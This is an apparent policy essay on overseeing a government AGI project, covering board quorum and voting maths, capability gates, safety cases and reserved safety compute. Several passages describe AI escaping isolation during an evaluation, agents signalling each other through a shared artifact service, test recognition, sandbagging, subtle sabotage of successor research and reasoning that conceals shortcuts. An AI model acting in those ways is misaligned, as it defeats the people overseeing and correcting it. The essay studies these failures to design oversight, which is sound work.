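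The NRC can impose its decisions on the companies it regulates. Its commissioners set policy and have the final say in disputes. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing, nearly 3,000 employees did most of the daily work of overseeing the country's 54 nuclear power plants. She considers the NRC the closest analogy for the board's authority and the DNFSB a useful model for the board's membership.

A government AGI project would resemble the nuclear weapons sites more than the commercial reactors, because it would be secret, important to national security and controlled by the same government that was supposed to supervise it. Congress gave binding powers to the body that regulates private companies, but only an advisory role to the one that oversees the weapons sites. Hastings-Woodhouse is therefore asking Congress to accept a stronger check on the government's own project than it accepted for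 those sites, and Congress might well offer another advisory board instead.

Recent vacancies at the DNFSB show how easily such a board can be weakened. Its chair retired in January 2025, which left two members and no quorum, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The acting chair, Thomas Summers, left that October when his second term ended. His departure left Patricia Lee, whose term lasts until October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 stops members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms expire, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. As of April 2026, DNFSB's *Press Releases* listed no new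 member. The board had also announced the loss of its quorum in October 2023.

The remaining member and the staff could still examine hazards. In October 2025, for example, the board sent the Energy Department a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). But after a year without a quorum, the agency would be able to offer only informal advice, not formal recommendations, according to The Spokesman-Review, which cited the GAO. The vacancies did not require the weapons sites to stop work.

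The NRC also came close to losing its quorum. It had only three commissioners for several months in 2025, after the president dismissed one and another resigned. Two new commissioners joined in December and restored its full membership, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission* (2026). One of them, Douglas Weaver, began a new five-year term in June 2026 (NRC, 2026).

However, the commission has lost many of the people who prepare its decisions. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. The net loss of 451 is about 15 percent of the workforce that Hastings-Woodhouse described. An AGI board could also have every seat filled but too few staff to examine the project's evidence.

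The effect of vacancies on an AGI board would depend on how Congress wrote the law. If the project needed the board's approval to proceed, it would have to wait whenever the board lacked a quorum. This would be the legal equivalent of OpenAI's system failing closed. A president who wanted to proceed would then have a strong reason to fill the seats quickly with agreeable people. If the law instead treated a missed deadline as approval, the president could get every model through by leaving the seats empty.

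### How often would the board be wrong?

A simple calculation shows what a supermajority would add. Suppose that five members review a dangerous model, and each has a 30 percent chance, independent of the others, of missing the danger and voting to proceed. The 30 percent figure is illustrative, since nobody knows how often real experts would be wrong about such a model.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, the model passes if at least three members miss the danger. The chance that exactly three miss it is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2 percent, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three members out of five. The chance that exactly four miss it is 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or 2.8 percent, and the chance that all five do is 0.3⁵, or 0.2 percent. The total is 16.3 percent. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the model passes only if four or five members miss the danger, and the chance of that is 3.1 percent.

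Real board members would rarely make independent mistakes, because they would often rely on the same information. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the project gives them a misleading briefing that fools all five. In the other 90 percent of cases, they vote as before. The chance that an unsafe model passes a 4-of-5 vote is now 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.031, or 12.8 percent, about four times the 3.1 percent chance when their mistakes were independent.

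A stricter rule also blocks more safe models. Suppose each member has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, again independently. Three members have to make that mistake to block the model under the 3-of-5 rule, but two are enough under the 4-of-5 rule. The table also includes a rule that requires all five votes.

| Votes needed to proceed | Unsafe model passes (independent errors) | Unsafe model passes (with a 10% chance of a misleading briefing) | Safe model blocked |
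|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 12.8% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 67.2% |

Requiring four votes to approve a model, instead of three, prevents many errors but blocks about a quarter of safe models. A cautious project might accept that, because blocking a safe model causes delay, while approving a dangerous one could be irreversible. Requiring five votes is much harder to justify. It would block two-thirds of safe models, and an unsafe one would still pass more than 10 percent of the time, because no voting rule can help when the same briefing has fooled everyone.

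Vacancies could weaken a supermajority requirement even if the rule stayed the same. If the law required two-thirds of the members voting, a full board of five would need four votes to approve a model, but a board with three members would need only two. If members erred independently, the chance of approving an unsafe model would rise from 3.1 percent to 21.6 percent. Congress could prevent this by requiring four votes regardless of vacancies.

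Once the voting rule is reasonably strict, better information helps more than better board members do. Suppose Congress appointed members who missed a danger 15 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. With the same 10 percent chance of a misleading briefing, an unsafe model would pass a 4-of-5 vote 10.2 percent of the time. If Congress instead kept the original members but halved the chance of a misleading briefing to 5 percent, it would pass 7.9 percent of the time.

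The board's access to the project's data centres and staff could therefore matter more than an extra vote. Members could read the original test results as well as the project's summary, and different members could question different technical teams. They could hear directly from the researcher who had stopped the run before a manager explained to all five members why it had been a false alarm.

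## What would have to be shown before the project scales up?

The board would need fixed points at which to question the project, and a standard for judging the answers. A capability gate is a point in development that a project may not pass until it has met stated safety conditions. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the burden of proof would fall on the technical team rather than the board, and the team would have to show that a model was safe enough before the project could proceed.

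### Where the gates would stand

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes gates at four points in the life of a single model. One comes before pre-training, once the team has planned the run. There is no model to test yet, so the evidence has to come from smaller models and forecasts, even though new abilities sometimes surprise a model's own developers. Another comes between pre-training and post-training, in which developers adapt the model to particular kinds of work and add safety features. By then the team can examine the model itself, though it is unfinished.

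At the gate before internal deployment, the board could approve only some uses of a model. It might let staff use the model to look for flaws in the project's own software but forbid them to use it to design the model's successor. The team would then have to return to the board whenever it wanted to connect the model to the internet, trust it with critical decisions, or give it more access to systems, data or computing power.

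The number of copies of a model should probably count too. According to 日本時事新聞, one of OpenAI's reasons for strict controls on research is that its researchers sometimes run models on a far larger scale than the public does. OpenAI's example was a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. One copy behaving well alone is weak evidence of how 10,000 copies would behave when they can divide up a task and exchange messages.

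In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed a further gate inside post-training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores.

Even with that addition, the list lacks safety conditions for the most dangerous tests, which a state project would need as well as conditions for the steps that follow them. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack broke out during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, 日本時事新聞 reported. Such tests give a model tools and a reason to attack something, and a team would normally run them to gather evidence for a gate.

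### Why reporting must come before stopping

A project would need two thresholds for each dangerous capability. The technical team would have to report its findings at the lower one, and work would have to stop at the higher one until the team had effective safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a significant buffer between the two thresholds. A model's abilities can grow unobserved between tests, tests can understate what it can do, and a board needs time to read a report and meet.

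The size of the buffer depends on how often the team tests. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

Suppose a project would stop if a model could complete 50 percent of the tasks in a test of bioweapon design. Each doubling of effective compute can add up to 15 points to the score, and the test can understate the model's ability by up to 10 points. A model that scores 25 percent might be able to complete 35 percent of the tasks, and it could reach 50 percent by the next doubling. The reporting threshold should therefore be no higher than 25 percent. If the team tested only at every fourfold increase in compute, the model could gain 30 points between tests, and the threshold would have to fall to 10 percent. These figures are invented,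 and a real project would need its own.

Such thresholds also need suitable tests. Many tests in use in 2025 could show only that a model was far from dangerous, so they stop being useful once models do well on them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop "limit evals", which would directly measure whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by guiding an amateur through the whole process of making and using a bioweapon. Limit evals would be expensive. A test also needs a score that triggers a response. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 listed the company's tests but not the scores that would require the company to act.

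OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds. The company may not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the first model the company placed at the Critical level, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level, and it confirmed the finding two weeks later, when the model already existed. Requiring safeguards during development gives little protection if a developer learns only after building a model that they were needed.

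A project could instead apply the threshold as soon as its forecasters expect a model to reach it. That would leave more time to prepare, but it would also give power to the forecasters, and a programme director who wanted to avoid a gate could press them to predict slower progress.

### The parts of a safety case

At each gate, the technical team would present a safety case. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case covers only a given context. A case for using a model on isolated computers would therefore not justify connecting it to the internet.

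A safety case's main claim has to be precise enough to be proved wrong. American reactor designers, for instance, must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the board set similar limits for AI, perhaps with a lower tolerance for irreversible loss of control than for other dangers. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are what the argument relies on but the team has not proved. The case should also list the events that would void it and name the people who vouch for each part.

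The table sketches a case for one of the most consequential decisions a project would face, whether to let a new model do AI research.

| Part | What the team might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next 90 days, up to 500 copies of the model can write and run experiments on isolated computers while the chance of loss of control stays below the board's limit. |
| Argument | The model is unlikely to attempt escape or sabotage. If it did, isolation would contain it, and monitoring would alert staff in time to stop it. |
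| Evidence | Results of alignment tests; the model's behaviour on replays of past research tasks; attempts by other strong models to break the isolation; the share of deliberately planted sabotage that the monitors catch. |
| Assumptions | The model does not recognise the tests. Its written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Isolation and monitoring will not fail together. |
| Conditions that void the case | Further training, extra copies or new permissions; contact with an outside network; a breakdown in monitoring; the end of the 90 days. |
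| Signatures | The technical lead for the evidence, the audit team for the safeguards, the risk-monitoring team for the estimate of risk, and the board for the decision. |

Hastings-Woodhouse would also require an emergency plan for dangers that appear after approval, as the NRC does before it licenses a nuclear power plant. The separate signatures prevent the technical lead, who wants to use the model and has the most to gain from approval, from being the only judge of the evidence.

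OpenAI already collects some of this evidence. It replays work records from its coding assistant, Codex, to see how a new model would behave on real tasks, and it repeatedly has groups of its strongest models try to break through its isolation, according to 日本時事新聞. The company relies on four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. It accepts that developers cannot yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so preventing harm depends mostly on isolation and monitoring.

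The failure rates of safety layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. Suppose isolation fails in 1 of every 100 serious attempts by a model to escape, and monitoring misses 1 attempt in 100. If the failures are unrelated, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But a model capable enough to break the isolation is probably also better than average at avoiding the monitoring. If monitoring misses 1 in 5 of the attempts that break the isolation, 1 attempt in 500 succeeds, 20 times as many.

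In the July attack, one weakness defeated two barriers. OpenAI's research computers got software components from an internal service called Artifactory. Agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged messages by writing files to the service, and they also reached the internet through it. A safety case written in June could have listed separation from other agents and from the internet as two safeguards, even though both depended on Artifactory.

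Better isolation would not fix the weakest part of the sketch, because the research is meant to produce code and results that people will take out of the isolated computers and use to build the next model. A model could deliberately influence its successor without escaping. It could write subtly flawed code, or report that a safety method worked when it did not, and the staff would carry the result out themselves. Tests with planted sabotage measure how often monitors catch tricks that people have thought of. To be sure of catching the others, experts would have to repeat much of the research, and the project would lose most of the speed that made the model attractive.

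### When a passed test shows little

The assumption that a model does not recognise its tests is also doubtful. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that by 2025 there was evidence that models could tell testing from real use and understand what their overseers wanted. A model with hidden aims could then behave well only while it believed it was being tested. It could also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call "sandbagging".

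Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise the test. Suppose that, before any testing, reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model would sabotage its work. Their test catches a saboteur 90 percent of the time and never flags a harmless model. After a pass, the chance that the model is a saboteur falls to 1.1 percent. But if a saboteur recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches it only 45 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to 5.8 percent. If a saboteur recognises the test 90 percent of the time, the chance after a pass is 9.2 percent, so the reviewers have learned almost nothing. Repeating the same test would not help much, because a model that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

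Tests can also miss failures because they are too short, even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on hard problems for long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused their access and designed new tests. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted than a short test would have offered. Here too, a team could have shown a board a full set of good results for the model and still been wrong about it.

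Reviewers can look for deception in a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat, and OpenAI tests for this before letting staff use a model in their ordinary work. But training could make the reasoning less informative. If a team penalised a model whenever it admitted to taking a shortcut, the model might learn to take just as many shortcuts without admitting them.

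A reviewer who counted only the shortcuts admitted in the written reasoning would then report a great improvement. A safety case that relies on written reasoning should therefore include a record of what the training rewarded and punished, since a reviewer could not learn this from the reasoning.

### Why gates must cover internal use

A state project could borrow part of its approach from current company practice. OpenAI's framework of November 2026, Managing frontier AI risk, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. During research, the model works in isolation. Once staff start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞.

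OpenAI therefore tests alignment before this move, including for specific failures such as getting around security restrictions. In *The AI policy window is open* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called the requirement for Astra a mandatory gate. The company also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

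Before public release, OpenAI runs a wider set of safety evaluations, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. This order makes sense for a company that sells access to its models. But a secret state project might never release a model, so if it copied OpenAI's stages, it might never reach outside testing. It would have to move those tests to the gate before internal deployment.

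Company rules can also be looser before a model's release than at the point of release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework restricts the release of models at the High level but requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Yet 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack in July.

A developer that distrusted a model could keep it for internal use only. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would not stop the model from sabotaging research or breaking out of a test. A company could even withhold a model for good safety reasons while using it to build a stronger one.

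### A compulsory wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law that would require frontier AI companies to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could make it much longer.

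Amodei's law would also require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and would let the government block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A state project could adopt the assessments and the wait without much change. The power to block would be harder to transfer, because the government would have to block its own project.

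As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving capabilities. The company could still use the model for safety research during those two weeks.

Critics think these periods are too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which would be only slightly weaker.

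Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calls the idea promising but would make the wait longer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stressed that these figures are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock's similar results come from the same group's modelling, so they do not independently confirm Lifland's.

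Olle Häggström was harsher about the 14-day promise. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of models would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI, so six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

These objections concern how much time the rule would provide. A more important problem for a safety board is that a wait ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. The rule would work well alongside a gate, which opens only when the evidence is good enough. A minimum wait would stop managers from demanding a decision within days and give reviewers time to study a finished model before it began to shape its successor. But if the evidence was still poor on day 90, the gate would have to stay shut.

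### When gates fall due faster than reviews

Rapid progress can leave too little time between gates for a thorough review. If effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, a gate at every *k*-fold increase falls due every 12 × log *k* / log *G* months. The table applies this formula to the companies' 2025 testing intervals, using illustrative growth rates of tenfold and a hundredfold a year.

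| Gate at every | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Fourfold increase | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Sixfold increase | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |

If effective compute grew tenfold a year and the project had a gate at every doubling, the board would have about 110 days between gates, enough to finish a 90-day review with nearly three weeks to spare. If it grew a hundredfold a year, the next gate would come after 55 days, with 35 days of the previous review still left. If the project kept growing during the review, its effective compute would roughly triple by the end, and the board would be voting on an outdated model.

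A working gate would prevent this by making the project wait. Each doubling would then take 145 days, with 55 days of growth and 90 days of review. Effective compute would grow less than sixfold a year instead of a hundredfold, assuming that researchers did not improve the algorithms during the reviews. This slowdown would give project leaders a strong reason to ask for shorter reviews.

Spacing the gates further apart would allow more time for each review. With a gate at every fourfold increase, even hundredfold growth would leave enough time for a 90-day review. But each review would then have to cover a larger jump in ability, and the buffer between reporting and stopping would have to be wider. The project could hire more reviewers instead, but they could not shorten a test that takes a month to run. AI systems could do some of the reviewing, but the board would then need a safety case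 for them as well, particularly if they were copies of the model under review.

### If nobody can write the case

The most serious objection to this system, which Hastings-Woodhouse concedes, is that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for far stronger models. In principle a team might base one on understanding a model's internal workings thoroughly, or on proving mathematically that it is safe, but both would need scientific breakthroughs. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can easily make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

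A critic could say that a gate nobody can pass amounts to a ban, and that officials who founded a project to build AGI would lower the standard before accepting a ban. OpenAI's wording shows how they might do this. The company thinks safety documentation should be compulsory now, but says only that it would "ideally" amount to a safety case. A board under pressure could accept a long document that described every safeguard without showing that the safeguards were enough.

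Hastings-Woodhouse replies that the project should wait. If the people who know a model best cannot explain why the next step is safe, that is evidence that the step may be dangerous. She applies the same reasoning to the tests themselves, arguing that clear evidence that researchers could not develop a mature science of evaluation in time should be enough to pause work on capabilities.

Amodei puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that safe AI is possible, but says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. While the evidence remains thin, work on a model would therefore continue under his rule but stop in Hastings-Woodhouse's project, which requires someone to show that the work is safe.

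Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible but does not think safety cases are currently the right way to control the pace. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and expects disputes whenever a government has to judge whether a particular model is too risky. A cap would be easier to enforce, since inspectors can measure computing power more reliably than a model's intentions. But a model built within the cap could be unsafe, so a state project would still need some kind of safety case before deploying it internally.

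The board could also grant partial approval. A team that could not justify letting a new model design its successor might still be able to justify 90 days of safety research on isolated computers, with people checking every result. The project could use that time to learn how to make the case it lacked. If it instead kept nearly all its researchers and chips on capabilities work, it would probably bring the board a more capable model without a better safety argument.

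## What would a reserved share of compute or money for alignment research achieve?

A board could hold a project at a gate for months and learn nothing if nobody was working on the missing evidence. A reserved share is a fraction of a project's compute, money or staff that it may spend only on alignment and safety research. Projects set the share in advance because safety researchers tend to lose out when managers reallocate resources every few weeks. A team building the next model can promise a better product by a set date in return for more chips, while a safety team often cannot say whether an experiment will work, and nobody sees the consequences of refusing it until much later.

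None of the main proposals for a government AGI project specifies what share of compute or money to reserve for alignment research. The two best-known figures come from a company's promise and an appeal by scientists.

### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use much of that compute to run it on a vast scale.

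The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, though one source said the shortage of chips held back more ambitious work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, which then disbanded the team of about 25 people.

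The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, nobody could have proved before July 2027 that it had broken the pledge. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the alignment problem rather than to the team, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

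### The call for a third

A larger figure appeared in *Science* the day before Kahn's story. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper had circulated in draft since the previous October. It described the fraction as comparable to spending on capabilities, and contrasted it with the 1 to 3 percent of AI publications that dealt with safety. It did not derive the fraction from an estimate of what the research would cost.

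The third would cover much more than alignment, including research on reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks. All of these deserve money, but a state project could meet the target by securing its own networks while spending almost nothing on making models pursue the right goals. Bengio and colleagues also warned that developers cannot solve these problems just by using more computing power, and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time.

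### What developers spend now

The best recent figure is far below both targets. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for that week's work, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower.

Six percent of research compute is also a smaller share of all compute. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took exactly 73 percent, a six percent share of it would give safety about 4.4 percent of the total. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool instead of by workload, so an auditor could not look up the actual share. The White House's accord with AI companies sets no amount of compute for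 safety research.

Counting publications is easier but less informative. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the safety share of companies' research but concedes that the connection between this measurement and what matters is doubtful. A secret project would publish little research, whether on safety or anything else.

### What a larger share might buy

Gan, an economist, modelled the 18 months between the full automation of coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capabilities, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. The chance of losing control of AI is then 75 percent, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that half of what developers learn about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root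 of the share of compute spent on safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

Even so, a larger share has a substantial effect in the model. Taking compute from customers to hold safety's share at 14.8 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 58 percent. If the developer instead spends 26 percent on safety until AI has covered the first 30 percent of the distance in capability, then returns to 5 percent, customers lose the same amount of service but the chance falls to 52 percent, because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. That would still be an appalling risk, and these figures are results of the model's assumptions, not forecasts.

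A state project might have no customers, so every chip it gave to safety would come from capabilities. Suppose such a project also needed 18 months with 95 percent of its compute on capabilities and 5 percent on safety. Under Gan's formulas, raising the safety share to a third would delay completion by only about two months and speed up safety learning by about 80 percent. The delay is short because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, and because the project's stock of chips doubles every six months. If progress depended more on compute, the delay would be longer.

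Gan also tested what happens when a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works, as a founding law would. In the ten versions of the model where safety work did not also advance capabilities, catastrophe risk was at most 0.3 percentage points higher with fixed shares than with shares chosen with full knowledge. When safety work did advance capabilities, the gap reached 5.9 points in the main comparison. The definition of safety research may therefore need more care than the exact percentage.

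### A share of what?

A reserved percentage means little unless the law defines the total it applies to. Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs took only a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments and other development work. A rule that reserved compute equal to 20 percent of the final run could therefore give safety research only a tiny share of the project's compute. The total should include experiments, failed runs and compute used by AI systems doing research, because a director could otherwise move work into any category the rule left out.

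The rule must also specify whether it reserves a fixed stock of chips or a share of each year's compute. OpenAI's pledge was based on the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the pledged amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it grew. The table shows a hypothetical project that starts with 100 units of compute and triples its total every year.

| | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
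|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Share if safety keeps its original 20 units | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Share if safety gets 5 units each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Units needed to keep safety at 20% | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 |

Threefold growth is realistic, because the world's AI compute capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI. A project that kept its promise exactly could be using 2 percent of its compute for safety within two years. Reserving a share of current compute, recalculated every month or quarter, avoids this. The law could also set a minimum number of chips, so that safety research did not shrink if the project's total fell.

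### Who decides what counts as safety work?

Much research serves both alignment and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment research and helped make chatbots commercially useful. A director could meet a target for alignment research by relabeling such work, without giving the safety teams any more chips.

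AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a way around the problem for private companies. The government would require them to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and, with limited exceptions, to publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could also use. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and could rise to about 25 percent once the rule was working.

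A secret project would find it much harder to publish its research, and publishing capability research could help its rival. Even for companies, the AI Futures Project expects a strict publication rule to push safety researchers away from the newest models, since they would have to reveal how those models work. It suggests instead that auditors check that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the results would improve the company's best models. A state project could do the same with cleared auditors. Researchers would label each job before running it, and the auditors would check a sample of the labels. The auditors could count only half of any job that served both safety and capabilities, which is crude but better than letting the director count all of it.

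The project also needs a rule for unused resources. Unspent money can sometimes be carried over to the next year, but unused computing time is lost. A small safety team might be unable to use a third of the project's chips in its first months, and a strict rule would encourage it to run wasteful experiments to protect its allocation. The project could instead lend idle chips to capabilities teams, which would repay the time later. But if compute triples every year, repaying the same number of chip-hours a year later returns only a third of the original share. Repayment should therefore be set as a percentage of the project's compute at the time of repayment, and safety jobs should be able to take the chips back at short notice. The project would also need to reserve money for hiring, since without enough safety researchers, the reserved chips would mostly benefit the teams borrowing them.

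### The genome project's set-aside

The US government has reserved part of a science budget for this kind of purpose before. When James Watson became head of the genome office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1988, he said that part of its budget should go to studying the ethical and social consequences of the work. The Human Genome Project, run by the NIH and the Energy Department, began in 1990 and set aside about 3 to 5 percent of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring the NIH to spend at least 5 percent of its genome project budget on this research.

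The ELSI programme was more successful than OpenAI's pledge in that the money arrived. It paid for research on genetic privacy, on how people responded to tests for diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and on whether insurers and employers might discriminate against people with particular genes. It also helped create a field of scholars who understood both genetics and law. Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act only in 2008, five years after the genome project ended. The act restricted how health insurers and employers could use genetic information, a problem that ELSI research had helped to define.

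Critics mainly objected that the programme's research was poorly connected to decisions. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in 1992 that the programme had no adequate way to turn its findings into policy, and called for an independent body to do so. A joint working group could study the effects of sequencing the genome and advise the two agencies, but it had no power over them and could not slow the sequencing.

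The comparison is imperfect because ELSI scholars needed insurers, employers and Congress to act on their work, while alignment researchers would produce methods that the project's own engineers could use, which should make useful results easier to adopt. But the project would find it harder to act on unwelcome results, because a finding that alignment was failing would be a reason to stop, whereas the genome project never had to choose between its ethics research and finishing the genome.

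### How Congress could fence the money

The US Constitution lets the government spend money only as Congress appropriates it, and federal law limits agencies to the purposes Congress specifies, which can be very broad. If Congress gave a project one lump sum for "AI research", the director could legally spend nearly all of it on capabilities, even if the committee asked for safety spending in its accompanying report. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such reports do not legally bind an agency, which can generally decide how to divide a lump sum.

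To reserve the money, Congress would have to put the minimum in the statute, for example by requiring that "not less than" 20 percent go to alignment research. A separate account would protect the money better. Agencies can usually move money between activities within one account, which is called reprogramming, although they often have to notify the appropriations committees. They can move money from one account to another, which is called a transfer, only if a law allows it.

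The Pentagon may transfer billions of dollars a year in this way. The law limits transfers to higher-priority needs arising from unforeseen military requirements, and forbids them for items that Congress has refused to fund. In 2019 the Trump administration used this power to move $2.5 billion towards a wall on the Mexican border, after Congress had approved much less for the wall than the president wanted. The Supreme Court let construction continue while the lawsuits went on. A defence secretary could probably describe news of a rival's progress as an unforeseen military requirement, so a law that reserved money for safety should also exempt that money from transfers.

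An administration can also leave money unspent. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits this, but allows a president to withhold funds for 45 days while asking Congress to cancel them. In August 2025 President Trump made such a request for $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. The Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding about $4 billion of it. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the safety money remain available until the project spent it.

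These laws control how money is spent but not how chips are used. A project could spend all of its safety budget on salaries and offices while its capabilities teams used the data centre. It might also get computing time from a company under a contract that did not price it separately. Congress would therefore have to reserve a share of computing time as well as a share of the budget, and require someone to report both.

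### When AI does the research

Once AI systems can do research, reserving compute for safety also reserves researchers. A project that could run 10,000 AI systems as researchers and reserved 20 percent of its compute would have 2,000 of them for safety, without hiring anybody. Hastings-Woodhouse wants safety teams to prepare for this by writing a plan, subject to board approval, that lists the alignment problems and experiments to give to these systems. Without a list, it would be easiest to assign them all to improving the next model, where results are simpler to measure.

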